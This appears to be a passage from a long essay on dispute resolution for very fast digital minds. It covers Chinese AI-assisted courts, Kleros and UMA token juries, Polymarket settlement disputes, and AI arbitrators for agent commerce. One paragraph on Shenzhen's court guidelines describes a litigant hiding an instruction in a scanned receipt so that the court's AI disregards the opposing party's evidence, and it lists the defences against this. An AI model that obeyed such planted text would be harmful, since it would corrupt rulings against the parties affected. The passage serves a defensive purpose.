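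If the percentage covers all 25,333 closed cases, about 430 led to an appeal. But parties who settled or withdrew had little to appeal, so a fairer comparison would be between the 430 and the cases that judges decided. If judges decided about as many cases as there were online hearings, the appeal rate would be around 7%. The Supreme People's Court's figure of 98% for all three courts may be stronger evidence, since Xinhua describes it as the share of parties who accepted first-instance judgments.

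Li finds that appeal rates fell by about 11 percentage points relative to other cities, though the estimate is only weakly significant, and interprets the fall as a sign of fairness. The extra lawsuits could equally explain the fall. If a court attracts many small claims that people would once have dropped, its appeal rate will fall even if its judges decide cases as before.

To measure quality more directly, Li had a language model score 9,526 judgments on a 100-point scale for their language, findings of fact, legal reasoning and argument. Relative to other cities, scores rose by 1.6 points in Hangzhou but fell by 3.0 in Guangzhou and 5.7 in Beijing, the source of the 98% figure. However, the model graded only the written judgments, and a well-written judgment can still reach the wrong result.

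### Shenzhen's drafting system

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court launched an AI system in June 2024 that covers 85 procedures in civil, criminal and administrative cases. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet on AI in Shenzhen's public services, the software checks new claims against the filing rules, organises the case file, and prepares an outline for the hearing. The judge reviews its work at every stage and can correct it. After the judge decides the result, the software drafts a judgment to match.

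The system can still affect what the judge notices. Judge Fu of Shenzhen said that in a complex loan case, the system flagged inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates. This led her to ask further questions and helped her resolve a long dispute in one hearing, according to Newsgd. By then, courts had used the system in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases.

Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 (50%) more than in 2024, according to court figures in Zheng (2026), *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. If judges worked the same hours in both years, they spent a third less time on each case. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the average would have fallen from about four hours per case to 2.7.

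It is hard to tell how much of this the software caused. The court compared one year with the next and had no comparison group of similar judges working without the system. Cases nationwide rose by 10.8% in 2025, so Shenzhen's judges might have had to handle more anyway. The system was also already running in the second half of 2024. The Beijing Internet Court handled 724 cases per judge in 2019 without a modern language model, though its cases were easier and each judge had three assistants or clerks.

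The court's other results have the same weakness. By March 2025 the average case was finishing 38 days sooner and the appeal rate had fallen by 24%. China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025) reports that 655 judges in Suzhou used an AI assistant in 132,000 cases over thirteen months, and that in most of them it roughly halved the time spent reading files and drafting documents. One would expect a language model to speed up those tasks. None of these numbers shows whether the decisions improved.

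Zheng reports that dozens more cities will adopt Shenzhen's system. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) reports that 23 courts across 11 provinces were already using it by spring 2026. The article also notes a concern that other regions may lack Shenzhen's technology companies and trained staff.

### The rule that a judge must decide

In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued a 20-article guideline on AI in the courts, described in Cao's *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* (2022). It called for a competent AI system to support judges by 2025, but AI may only assist judges, who must make the decisions themselves. Liu Guixiang, a judge of that court, repeated the rule in September 2025 and warned of bias, opacity and leaks of private data, as Yoo reported in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*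 (2025). In its March 2026 work report, the court again made judges solely responsible for their cases. A further opinion from September 2026 covers lawsuits about AI, including questions such as who is liable for the harm it does, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026).

Shenzhen's own guidelines on AI agents are more detailed. In *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, Meng and Liu (2026) drafted them for the Shenzhen court and three research institutions. A judge must personally decide which evidence to accept, what happened, which law applies and who wins. The software may not offer "judgment suggestions" or produce a conclusion with one click, and it should block users who ask for either. Meng and Liu warn that a judge's role could become hollow if the judge orders the system to write a judgment and skips the intermediate steps.

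The guidelines also treat litigants as possible attackers. The seller of the coat could hide an instruction in a scanned receipt for the model to disregard the buyer's evidence. If the model had long-term memory, the instruction might also affect later cases. The guidelines therefore forbid courts, in principle, from giving an agent raw case documents, and require them to separate its memory by case and clear it after each task. If an agent behaves abnormally, the system should stop it, return to a safe state and call a human. A court whose judges were copies of one another would need at least these protections.

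The Chinese rule would make a court far too slow for kilo-ems, who would wait almost four subjective months for 2.7 hours of a human judge's work. A judge could go faster by approving drafts after a glance, but then the software would in effect decide the case, which the rule is meant to prevent.

### Similar cases and deviation warnings

Even when a human makes the decision, software can influence it by showing how other judges ruled. China's national system for finding similar cases started in January 2018. It compares the type of case, facts, disputed issues and applicable law with those of past judgments, and shows the judge the closest matches. Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier decisions as English or American courts often must, but the Supreme People's Court wanted similar cases to have similar outcomes and told judges to search for them.

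A deviation warning compares the judge's draft with the results of the matched cases. Suppose that in 200 cases about misdescribed clothing, nearly every successful buyer received between one and three times the price. If the judge drafts an award of ten times the price, the software flags it. The judge may then reconsider, give reasons for the difference, or have to explain it to a superior. In one version of Shanghai's criminal justice software, a prosecutor who arrests someone against the software's recommendation may have to justify the decision or face a later check.

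A warning is reliable only if the software has compared the judgment with similar cases. Chinese food safety law, for example, allows some buyers to claim ten times the price, so a correct award over fake milk powder would look extreme if the software compared it with clothing cases. The national system reportedly found similar cases with 63.7% accuracy overall and 85.5% for the ten most common types of civil and criminal case. These figures date from around 2018, and today's language models can probably match cases better, but someone still has to decide which similarities matter.

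### Consistency and who controls it

Supporters of these tools argue that a buyer's refund should not depend on which judge gets the case. Consistent decisions also help people settle, because both sides can predict what a court would do. If a local official presses a judge to favour a company, the favour is harder to hide when similar cases have visibly gone the other way.

In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin (2026) studied Shanghai's "206" system, which uses more than 50 variables to recommend sentences. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time than cases without it. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the system's help, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. Wu and Lin also think the system reduced arbitrary detention.

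The higher acceptance rate may mean that the recommendations were better, but it may also mean that judges were seeing similar advice from the same system. In that case, their agreement with the prosecutors would be little evidence that the sentence was right. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors struggled to depart from the system's number once they had seen it, even when the facts of a case might have justified it. When something went wrong, prosecutors, judges and developers could all blame one another. Defence lawyers had no access to the system and often didn't know that anyone had used it.

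The software's designers decide which facts make two cases alike and which past judgments the software learns from. If they leave out a fact that should matter, judges who properly consider that fact will look inconsistent. In Shanghai, the companies' claims of trade secrecy prevented outsiders from checking these decisions. The choice of designer can also create a conflict of interest. Alibaba is a party in most of the online disputes that Hangzhou's internet court resolves, according to *China's E-Justice Revolution*, and an Alibaba subsidiary supports the court's technology.

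Court leaders also gain power, because software that tracks every case lets them monitor the judges. Zhu and Finder describe a unified national platform for supervising each case from start to finish, alongside a system in which senior court leaders review judges' work. Supervision can catch corruption and carelessness, but it can also discourage judges from making correct but unusual decisions, particularly in a court system that answers to the Communist Party. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?*, examines platforms in Jiangxi and Yibin that automate this oversight, and describes where it may lead as a "digital iron cage".

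Warnings could also narrow the range of decisions over time. If judges respond by moving unusual awards closer to the average, next year's database will contain fewer of them, and the software will flag smaller differences. An error common to most past judgments would become harder to correct.

Wu and Lin suggest that judges form their own view before consulting the AI, and that the defence have access to the same tools. The first safeguard takes little effort and would leave a record of how often the software changed a judge's mind. A court could also send its deviation warnings to an independent reviewer, who would look for errors but have no control over the judge's career.

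New kinds of dispute would still be a problem. The Hangzhou Internet Court once ruled that someone who knowingly bought fake milk powder to claim ten times the price was not a consumer, and refused the claim. A deviation check might well have flagged that ruling, because earlier buyers of fake food had received the money. Because kilo-ems would invent new bargains so quickly in clock time, their judges would often find no similar cases, or only old ones that supported the wrong ruling.

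## Paid crowd jurors on blockchains

In Kleros, a dispute system on the Ethereum blockchain, programs run the procedure, and strangers who have each put down a deposit vote on who should win. Unlike the judges in China's internet courts, these strangers aren't professionals and have no superiors to review their work. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), all members of the Kleros team, argue in *Kleros* that money can give the strangers a reason to be honest, so the parties don't have to trust them.

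### How a Kleros case works

Suppose the designer and the client had agreed to use Kleros. Their case would go like this:

1. When they sign the contract, the client puts the fee in escrow with a program. The contract names Kleros, picks one of its specialised courts, and lists the possible rulings, such as "pay the designer", "refund the client" and "allow another week".
2. People who want to be jurors buy Kleros's digital token, PNK, and stake some of it, which means locking it up as a deposit.
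3. When the client refuses to pay, one of the parties opens a dispute. Somebody pays the jurors' fees in advance, and both sides submit evidence.
4. A program draws jurors at random. Someone who has staked twice as many tokens is twice as likely to get each seat.
5. Each juror sends in a digital fingerprint of their vote mixed with a secret random number. When voting closes, the jurors reveal their votes and numbers, and the program checks them against the fingerprints. Until then, nobody can see the votes or copy them.
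6. The ruling with the most votes wins, and the escrow program pays out.

Jurors are drawn in proportion to the tokens they stake because a blockchain doesn't show whether several accounts belong to the same person. If every account had the same chance, someone could improve their odds by opening more accounts. With chances proportional to stake, splitting tokens among accounts gains nothing. However, one large holder can win several seats on the same jury and cast several votes.

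Jurors on the losing side forfeit part of their deposits to the winning side:

payment per winning vote = (fees + lost deposits) / number of winning votes.

Suppose the fee is $10 per juror and each juror stakes $20 in tokens. Two jurors vote for the designer and one for the client. The two in the majority split the $30 in fees and the dissenter's $20, so each earns $25. If all three had agreed, each would have earned $10.

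The deposit also has to discourage jurors from voting without reading the file. Suppose careful jurors pick the winning side 90% of the time and value their effort at $5 a case. By Lesaege and colleagues' formulas, a careful juror on a panel with two others nets about $5 on average, while one who tosses a coin loses about $3.35. But if designers win 70% of the cases in this court, a juror who always votes for the designer makes about $3.30 a case for no work. With a $40 deposit, that juror would instead lose about $1.15 a case, while the careful juror's earnings would barely change.

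### From three jurors to fifteen

The loser can appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so three jurors become seven, then fifteen, then thirty-one. Kleros settles each round's payments only after the last appeal, according to the final result. In this example, the designer wins the first round, the client wins on appeal, and the designer appeals again and loses.

| Round | Votes for designer | Votes for client | Jurors' fees | Payment per vote for client |
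|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | $30 | $70 |
| First appeal | 2 | 5 | $70 | $22 |
| Second appeal | 4 | 11 | $150 | $21 |

Everyone who voted for the designer loses $20 a vote, including the two jurors in the first majority. The one juror who disagreed with them collects all of that round's fees and both lost deposits. Jurors therefore have a reason to disagree with their own panel if they expect a later panel to overrule it.

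The three rounds cost $250 in fees, and a fourth would add $310, so few people would take a small dispute that far. Under some contracts both sides must fund an appeal, and a side that doesn't pay loses by default. Outsiders can fund the side they think is right and earn part of the other side's stake if it wins. Lesaege and colleagues admit that this won't always help. The two sides' funders must together cover the jurors' fees, so backing either side of an evenly balanced case may lose money on average.

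After enough appeals, a case moves up to a more general court, and eventually to the General Court, which has the most jurors and the least specialised. Under that court's policy, for example, jurors who can't read Korean should uphold the earlier ruling in a dispute about an English-to-Korean translation if they see no sign of bribery or another attack. An appeal at that level can therefore catch corruption, but it won't correct an honest mistake about the translation.

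### Why honesty might pay

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. That is a better choice than others only because each person expects the other to think of it. Answers like this are called Schelling points.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, proposed using Schelling points to establish facts. A program could ask many strangers whether it rained in Paris this morning, then reward those who gave the majority answer. The truth is the easiest answer to agree on without talking, so everyone expects the others to give it. Kleros applies the same idea to disputes and assumes that an honest, fair ruling will be the Schelling point.

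Lesaege and colleagues prove only that a juror whose vote affects neither the other votes nor the final outcome does best by voting for whichever ruling is most likely to win in the end. Honest voting therefore pays only when jurors expect the honest answer to win. A juror who is sure the client is right, but sees a 60% chance that the designer will win, should vote for the designer.

Hochgürtel and the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmueller object in a 2026 post, *Guessing Is Not Judging*, that many disputes have no Schelling point. If the right answer were obvious, the parties would usually settle, so the cases that reach a jury tend to be ones on which reasonable people disagree. This is true of many contract disputes, but some people refuse to pay an obvious debt, and others disappear. In Kleros's own example, a programmer stops answering a customer's emails. Jurors might easily agree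 on such a case even though the parties never settled it.

Lesaege and colleagues reply that even without an obvious answer, some rulings will seem more likely than others. They accept that honest jurors will sometimes lose tokens, as long as these jurors earn more than they lose overall. That would keep people willing to serve as jurors, but it doesn't help a party who loses a case because the jurors guessed badly.

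Even the list of possible rulings can create the wrong Schelling point. If jurors can choose between a refund and giving the designer seven, eight or nine more days, those who favour more time may split their votes. The refund might then win even though more jurors want an extension, and jurors who foresee this may vote for the refund too.

Jurors can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a wrong expectation about how the others will vote. Hochgürtel calls this a "phony" focal point. Suppose jurors hearing a freelance designer's case in a software court think that most of the others are freelancers who will side with the designer. They then have a reason to vote for the designer whatever the evidence, and the votes will seem to confirm the prejudice even if few jurors hold it. An appeal would help only if jurors expected the larger panel to see the case differently.

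### Bribes and large shareholdings

Bribing three jurors is cheap, but after an appeal the briber has to bribe seven more, then fifteen. In a cleverer attack, known as "p + epsilon", the attacker promises to pay jurors for a wrong vote only if that vote loses, so a successful attack may cost nothing.

In the three-juror case, the attacker wants the designer to win and offers $31 to any juror who votes for the designer and ends up on the losing side. If the other two jurors vote for the client, the bribe covers the juror's lost $20 deposit and leaves $11, $1 more than an honest vote would earn. If the other two vote for the designer, joining them earns $10 and opposing them loses $20. Voting for the designer is therefore never worse in that round. If all three jurors reason this way, the designer wins and the attacker pays nobody.

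Kleros's payment rule makes this attack harder when jurors expect an appeal. If two jurors take the bribe and a later panel reverses them, the honest juror gets $70. To match that, the bribe would have to be $90, because it must also cover the lost deposit. *Decentralized justice*, a 2023 review by Ast, George and colleagues, most of them Kleros staff, concludes that sharing out lost deposits this way makes the attack much more expensive than paying the majority a fixed reward would. Jurors can also resist the attack by taking the bribe only some of the time. If enough of them stay honest, the wrong side loses and the attacker has to pay the jurors who voted for it.

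An attacker with enough tokens can get a majority of the seats on a panel without bribing anyone. The table shows the chance that a single holder does so.

| Jurors | Holder has 30% of staked tokens | Holder has 60% of staked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 7 | 13% | 71% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% |

Larger panels protect the parties from someone with a minority of the tokens, but they make a majority holder more certain to win.

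Lesaege and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could buy half the tokens. There might not be enough for sale, and heavy buying would drive up the price. A successful attack would also destroy much of the tokens' value, because nobody wants a dishonest court. As a last resort, the other users could move to a copy of the system in which the attacker's tokens were worthless, although Kleros had no formal procedure for this in 2021. These arguments are strongest for an outsider who would have to buy the tokens to win one dispute, and weaker for someone who already holds them and has a large bet on the result.

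### Token votes with real money at stake

Kleros had completed just over 1,500 cases by 2023, far more than any similar system but far fewer than the 600,000-plus that Taobao's volunteer jurors decided in less than two years. Two rivals, Aragon and Jur, were no longer maintained by then. Much more money now depends on UMA than on Kleros, because UMA's token holders settle disputes for the prediction market Polymarket. The Defiant (2026) reports that Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by June, more than in all of 2025.

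People on Polymarket buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. After the event, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer stands. Anyone who disagrees can post a matching bond, which leads to a new proposal. If someone disputes the new proposal too, UMA's token holders debate the question on the chat service Discord and then vote, with one vote per staked token. As at Kleros, voters outside the majority lose part of their stake.

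These are the timings in Polymarket's current documentation, with the three-day voting period from Kleros's 2021 example for comparison.

| Stage | Clock time | How long it feels at *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UMA challenge window | 2 hours | 83 days |
| UMA debate | 24–48 hours | 2.7–5.5 years |
| UMA vote | About 48 hours | 5.5 years |
| Whole UMA dispute | 4–6 days | 11–16 years |
| Kleros voting period | 3 days | 8.2 years |

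Polymarket uses a program, rather than a vote, to settle bets on whether a price will go up or down. The program compares two readings from an agreed price feed.

### The "permanent" peace with Iran

In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Polymarket traders had staked more than $345 million on whether and when the two countries would make peace (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market*). More than $120 million of that was on a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The rules required the agreement to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or to otherwise clearly signal a "lasting end to hostilities".

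The question went to UMA's voters, who chose "Yes". While voting was still open, more than 99% of the voting power backed that answer, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*. Losing bettors told CTech that nobody had published a signed document by the deadline and that the formal signing came on 17 June. They also said the two sides had still been talking about a 60-day extension to negotiate a final ceasefire. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reported that some threatened to sue.

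The rules didn't settle whether an announcement was enough, so the voters may have chosen a defensible reading. But the 99% refers to voting power, which is concentrated in a few accounts. Nine wallets, or blockchain accounts, control about half of UMA's voting power, according to an analysis of more than 6,400 voting addresses cited in Yellow's *Polymarket Freezes $345M Iran Bet Over One Word*. They have been on the winning side in nearly every dispute. That could mean they judge well, or that their own votes decide the result. A small holder who expects them to vote "Yes" also has a reason to vote "Yes", because voting "No" would probably lose tokens. The Schelling point is then the answer that voters expect from the nine anonymous account holders.

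Earlier disputes had raised the same suspicion. In March 2025 Polymarket settled a $7 million market as if Ukraine had agreed to President Trump's minerals deal, though there was no agreement. One large holder had cast a substantial share of the "Yes" votes, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations but refused to issue refunds.

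Later that year, people bet $237 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. UMA's voters had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, and they ruled the same way again. Angry users pointed to news reports that called the outfit a suit and accused large holders of manipulation, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that the May ruling had given voters an obvious answer to agree on, whether or not it was right.

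In August 2025 UMA adopted new rules that let only approved accounts propose answers, though anyone could still dispute them. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes the change as a response to concerns about manipulation. The change also addressed delays of up to four days caused by inexperienced users proposing answers too early. Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone. The new rules did not change the vote, so large holders had as much power over the Iran market as before.

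UMA's newer contracts rely more on trusted people. OpenZeppelin (2026) audited them in July and found that a trusted operator has to finalise each result, and that nothing on the blockchain limits how long a question can stay open. If UMA's process stalls, an administrator or arbitrator at Polymarket can set the result. A kilo-em might want that safeguard, since a month's delay would feel like 82 years to it. But it would have to trust the person setting the result, and these systems were supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

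### Voters with bets on the outcome

Chepkova (2026) reported in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that a Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reported that at least one voter had money at stake in over 300 disputes, nearly one in five over a year. Barron's (2026) found a much higher rate in a random sample of 50 votes from a recent four-month period. Voters had live bets in 36 of the 50, and in all 36 they voted the way they had bet.

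That doesn't prove they were dishonest, since someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "Yes" will both bet on it and vote for it. But a court would normally remove a juror with money on the verdict, because nobody can tell sincerity from self-interest. Trading also continues during a dispute, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, so a large holder could buy more of the side it was about to vote for.

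Polymarket told Barron's that voters have strong financial reasons not to vote against a verifiable outcome, because they lose tokens for incorrect votes. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said the potential conflicts of interest were too small to matter. The penalty discourages a lone cheat, but UMA treats the majority's answer as correct, so if large holders with bets form the majority, those who voted against them lose tokens. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a July 2026 lawsuit also alleges that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes is open to manipulation.

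### Whether guessing is judging

Kleros has claimed that its process fits "the structures and frameworks of a legally binding arbitration protocol". If its rulings are arbitral awards, winners can ask courts in more than 170 jurisdictions to enforce them under the New York Convention of 1958. Lesaege and colleagues were more cautious in 2021, using the word "arbitration" informally and describing the legal status of Kleros's decisions as a subject of research.

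Hochgürtel argues that neither Kleros nor UMA produces arbitral awards, even when the majority is right. Arbitrators must look for the answer that the facts and the law best justify, while a Kleros juror earns money by predicting what other jurors will choose. Members of a tribunal can test one another's arguments, and an arbitrator sitting alone must give reasons that others can criticise. Kleros hides the votes until voting closes, then counts them without weighing anyone's reasons.

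One difficulty with this argument is that professional judges make predictions too. A trial judge who dislikes being overruled thinks about what the appeal court will say, and we still call the result a judgment. Kleros also gives its jurors written policies for assessing evidence, and many of them may simply follow these without trying to predict the vote. Hochgürtel could answer that the trial judge still has a duty to get the case right, and that nobody fines a judge for being in the minority. Lesaege and colleagues have proposed a special court to penalise jurors who break the rules, for example by submitting gibberish where a court requires reasons. That would make Kleros more like arbitration, but jurors would still earn money by agreeing with the majority.

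The label matters less when the disputed money is already in escrow than when the client has emptied the account and the designer has to pursue the client's other property. It can also matter to the loser, since a court can annul an award reached through an unfair procedure. Human courts would be too slow to help kilo-ems enforce or annul awards, so kilo-ems would depend on escrow and appeals within the system.

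### Juries of digital minds

Most of the waiting at Kleros and UMA is there because the voters are human. The juror in Kleros's example, a software developer in Nairobi, reads the evidence on the bus home from work. A juror at *k* = 1,000 could get the same three days of thinking time in 4.3 minutes of clock time. UMA's six-day maximum would shrink to less than nine minutes, and its two-hour challenge window to seven seconds.

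Ethereum adds a block only about every twelve seconds, so that window could open and close between two blocks. If drawing the jurors, collecting the hidden votes and revealing them each took one block, a round would take at least 36 seconds, which a kilo-em would experience as ten hours. As with Arbitrum's challenge window, guarding against blocked messages would require a longer window or a faster ledger.

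One proposed method of drawing jurors deliberately includes a delay. The parties each contribute to a starting number, and a computer then runs the result through a long chain of calculations that nobody can split among several machines. The chain has to take longer than the contribution period, so that no party can work out who the jurors will be in time to change its contribution. Lesaege and colleagues expected this to take a few hours, which a kilo-em would experience as months. But if fast parties needed only seconds to contribute, the chain could be much shorter.

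Making the votes independent would be harder. Jurors copied from the same mind would share errors, like the copied judges discussed earlier, and Kleros's payments could make this worse. Suppose three copies of one mind sit on the same jury. Each knows that the others will probably do whatever it does. If all three vote for the first party named in the file without reading any further, they will agree, and each will earn $10 for no work. Hiding the votes wouldn't prevent this, because the copies don't need to see one another's votes to match them.

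Only an appeal to different jurors could penalize copies that take a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is right half the time, careful reading is right 90% of the time and costs each copy $5 of effort, and an appeal against a wrong ruling always succeeds. With $20 deposits, careful reading pays better only if people who wrongly lose appeal more than about 42% of the time. When the first appeal costs $70 in fees, many of them would not appeal in small cases.

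The copies could do harm without any such scheme. A clan that owned 30% of the staked tokens would hold a majority on 22% of three-member juries, and if its members thought alike, their shared way of thinking would decide those cases. The token rule can't prevent this because it counts only deposits, regardless of how jurors are related. Kleros has planned courts that accept only jurors on a register of distinct humans, with one vote each. A court for digital minds might instead register lineages and allow only one juror from each. Somebody would then have to decide how long two copies must live apart before they count as different jurors.

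## Dispute services built for AI agents

The jurors at Kleros and UMA work at human speed, but some parties to deals are already much faster. AI agents can compare products, fill a cart, check out and pay on behalf of someone who never sees the seller's website, according to Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks “Pay”*. Many agents still need a person to confirm the purchase or must stay within a preset limit. Without those restrictions, two agents can agree on terms and exchange money in seconds.

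Deals between AI agents are the closest thing we have to contracts between fast minds, except that the person or company behind each agent bears the loss and waits for the outcome. Designers of dispute services for agents can therefore allow days for each step, even though a kilo-em would experience those days as years. Most of their designs have not yet been put into use, and there are very few real cases to learn from.

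### Proving what two agents agreed

In a 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure*, Bridget McCormack, then president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and the law professor David Hoffman argue that the legal system is unprepared for such deals. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor summarises their reasons. Contract law relies on human assent, notice and intent, which are hard to find when software accepts terms that nobody has read. The company behind the software may still have to honour the deal if, for instance, it later ratifies it. Errors can also repeat across millions of transactions. An agent that overpays by $2 on each of a million purchases costs its owner $2 million, though no single purchase would be worth a dispute. Some digital payments are also irreversible, which rules out a chargeback.

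The American Arbitration Association (AAA) sells dispute resolution, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The gap in the law may also be narrower than the paper's title suggests. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* notes that an American model statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, already provides for contracts between electronic agents whose actions no individual reviewed. Hoffman observes that courts have usually adapted old doctrines to new technology case by case, and it is an open question whether they can do so again.

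The argument is stronger on proof. People who make a deal leave messages and drafts and can later say what they understood, but two agents may leave partial or conflicting records.

In June 2026 the AAA and Integra Ledger, a technology company, introduced the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that ties a deal's terms to its payment. Before paying, the buyer's agent fetches the terms and checks that they match the digital fingerprint the seller quoted. The fingerprint then goes on record with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about the terms, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its own copy, and so can a court.

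The terms can also include the governing law and a way to resolve disputes. Level 4 of the draft Legal Context Protocol specification has fields for the method, the jurisdiction, a contact for filing, and a fingerprint of the dispute clause. An agent could read these before buying and refuse a seller whose contracts require every complaint to go to a distant court.

If the designer and the client from the earlier example had used the protocol, it would have proved that their contract never mentioned the odd ledger format, which they already agree on. They disagree about whether the program had to handle the format anyway, and a fingerprint can't settle that. The AAA states that the protocol makes an agreement provable but does not make it enforceable.

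Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among the founding contributors. Their involvement shows that large firms are interested, but not how many deals include the fingerprints or whether one has ever been decisive in a dispute.

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has separately built an AI arbitrator, which opened for cases on 3 November 2025, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Mayer Brown's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* (2025) calls it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. It takes two-party construction disputes in which both sides have agreed to use it and to rely on documents alone, with no hearing, so it isn't a court for agents. The AAA trained it on the reasoning of human arbitrators in past construction cases.

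The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the steps:

1. Each side submits its claims and arguments, its evidence and the law it relies on.
2. The AI summarises these submissions, and the parties correct its mistakes.
3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues. The parties comment on it.
4. The AI analyses each main issue for a human arbitrator, who edits the summaries and gives feedback on the analysis.
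5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it, makes the final decision and issues it.

The parties can correct a wrong date, but they never see the analysis in step 4 or the draft in step 5, so they can't object to a bad inference until it appears in the final award. The human arbitrator is supposed to catch such errors, but only after reading the AI's argument for the result. Shanghai's prosecutors found it hard to depart from a recommended sentence once they had seen it, and an arbitrator with a finished draft may have the same difficulty.

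The AAA reports "early results" of cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. But according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AI arbitrator had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The savings must therefore come from tests or from cases decided since then, and the AAA doesn't explain which. Someone who expects to lose, or who benefits from delay, has little reason to agree to a faster process. The Dutch and European platforms failed because they didn't get this consent from both sides.

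Quinn Emanuel expected the AAA to extend the tool to other types of cases later in 2026. The AAA has also released a Resolution Simulator, which uses one side's submission to make a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might decide. In July 2026 it set up a panel for disputes over blockchains and the programs that run on them, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes* (2026).

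The law limits how much of the work a human arbitrator can hand over to AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that Canadian judges set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, apparently the first decision of its kind. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors, such as invented cases.

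The human arbitrator also limits the speed. If a case that used to take 100 days now takes 75, a kilo-em would still experience a wait of 205 years. In a video that Quinn Emanuel quotes, the AAA says nobody would trust an AI arbitrator that answered two seconds after someone pressed a button. That's probably true of human parties, but a kilo-em would experience those two seconds as 33 minutes, which might be long enough for it to believe the arbitrator had read the file.

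### A protocol for agents' disputes

Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI, a company that builds services for agents, proposes a faster design. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) sets out an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, a common set of messages and rules that different companies' software could use to run a dispute from start to finish. Its first version covers only disputes between American businesses.

Stone's worked example begins when a small business tells its agent to book a hotel in Portland. The agent pays $250 for a room in Portland, Maine, but the owner meant Portland, Oregon. The dispute then goes through these states:

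1. *Flagged.* The agent notices the problem and alerts its owner. The alert lapses if the owner does nothing for 72 hours.
2. *Filed.* The owner files a dispute and pays a fee of 10% of the price, here $25. The payment stays in escrow.
3. *Assigned.* A random draw picks AI arbitrators from a list that both sides accepted in advance. Anyone can check that the draw was fair.
4. *Evidence open.* Each side submits up to 20 files. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can quietly replace an earlier file.
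5. *Under review*, then *ruled.* The arbitrators have four hours to release the money to the seller, refund the buyer or split it.
6. *Settled.* The payment system carries out the ruling.

In the example, the arbitrators blame an ambiguous instruction and give the buyer $175 and the hotel's side $75. The buyer also gets half the filing fee back.

The loser can appeal by paying one and a half times the original fee. Five new arbitrators hear the appeal, four of them must agree, and their decision is final. Deals above $1,000 start with human arbitrators and have longer deadlines. The table gives the time limits in Stone's draft.

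| Stage | Up to $1,000, AI panel | Felt at *k* = 1,000 | Larger deals, human panel | Felt at *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to open a dispute | 72 hours | 8.2 years | 14 days | 38 years |
| Time to rule | 4 hours | 5.5 months | 24 hours | 2.7 years |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 1.4 years | 48 hours | 5.5 years |
| Money held in escrow | 7 days | 19 years | 21 days | 57 years |

The AI panel has four hours, while the buyer has three days to complain. Stone sets the longer limits for people because only the owner can file. An agent may raise an alert, but under American agency law it is a tool for carrying out the owner's wishes and has no claim of its own. If the owner says nothing, the seller normally gets paid when the window closes. Letting only the owner file would be wrong for a digital mind that traded on its own account, since the mind would suffer the loss but someone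 else would decide whether to complain.

The draft is inconsistent about what happens when the arbitrators miss their deadline. A table of settings gives the buyer a refund, while a later section recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing new arbitrators. The later rule is better because an automatic refund would let a dishonest buyer win by flooding the arbitrators with work until they ran out of time.

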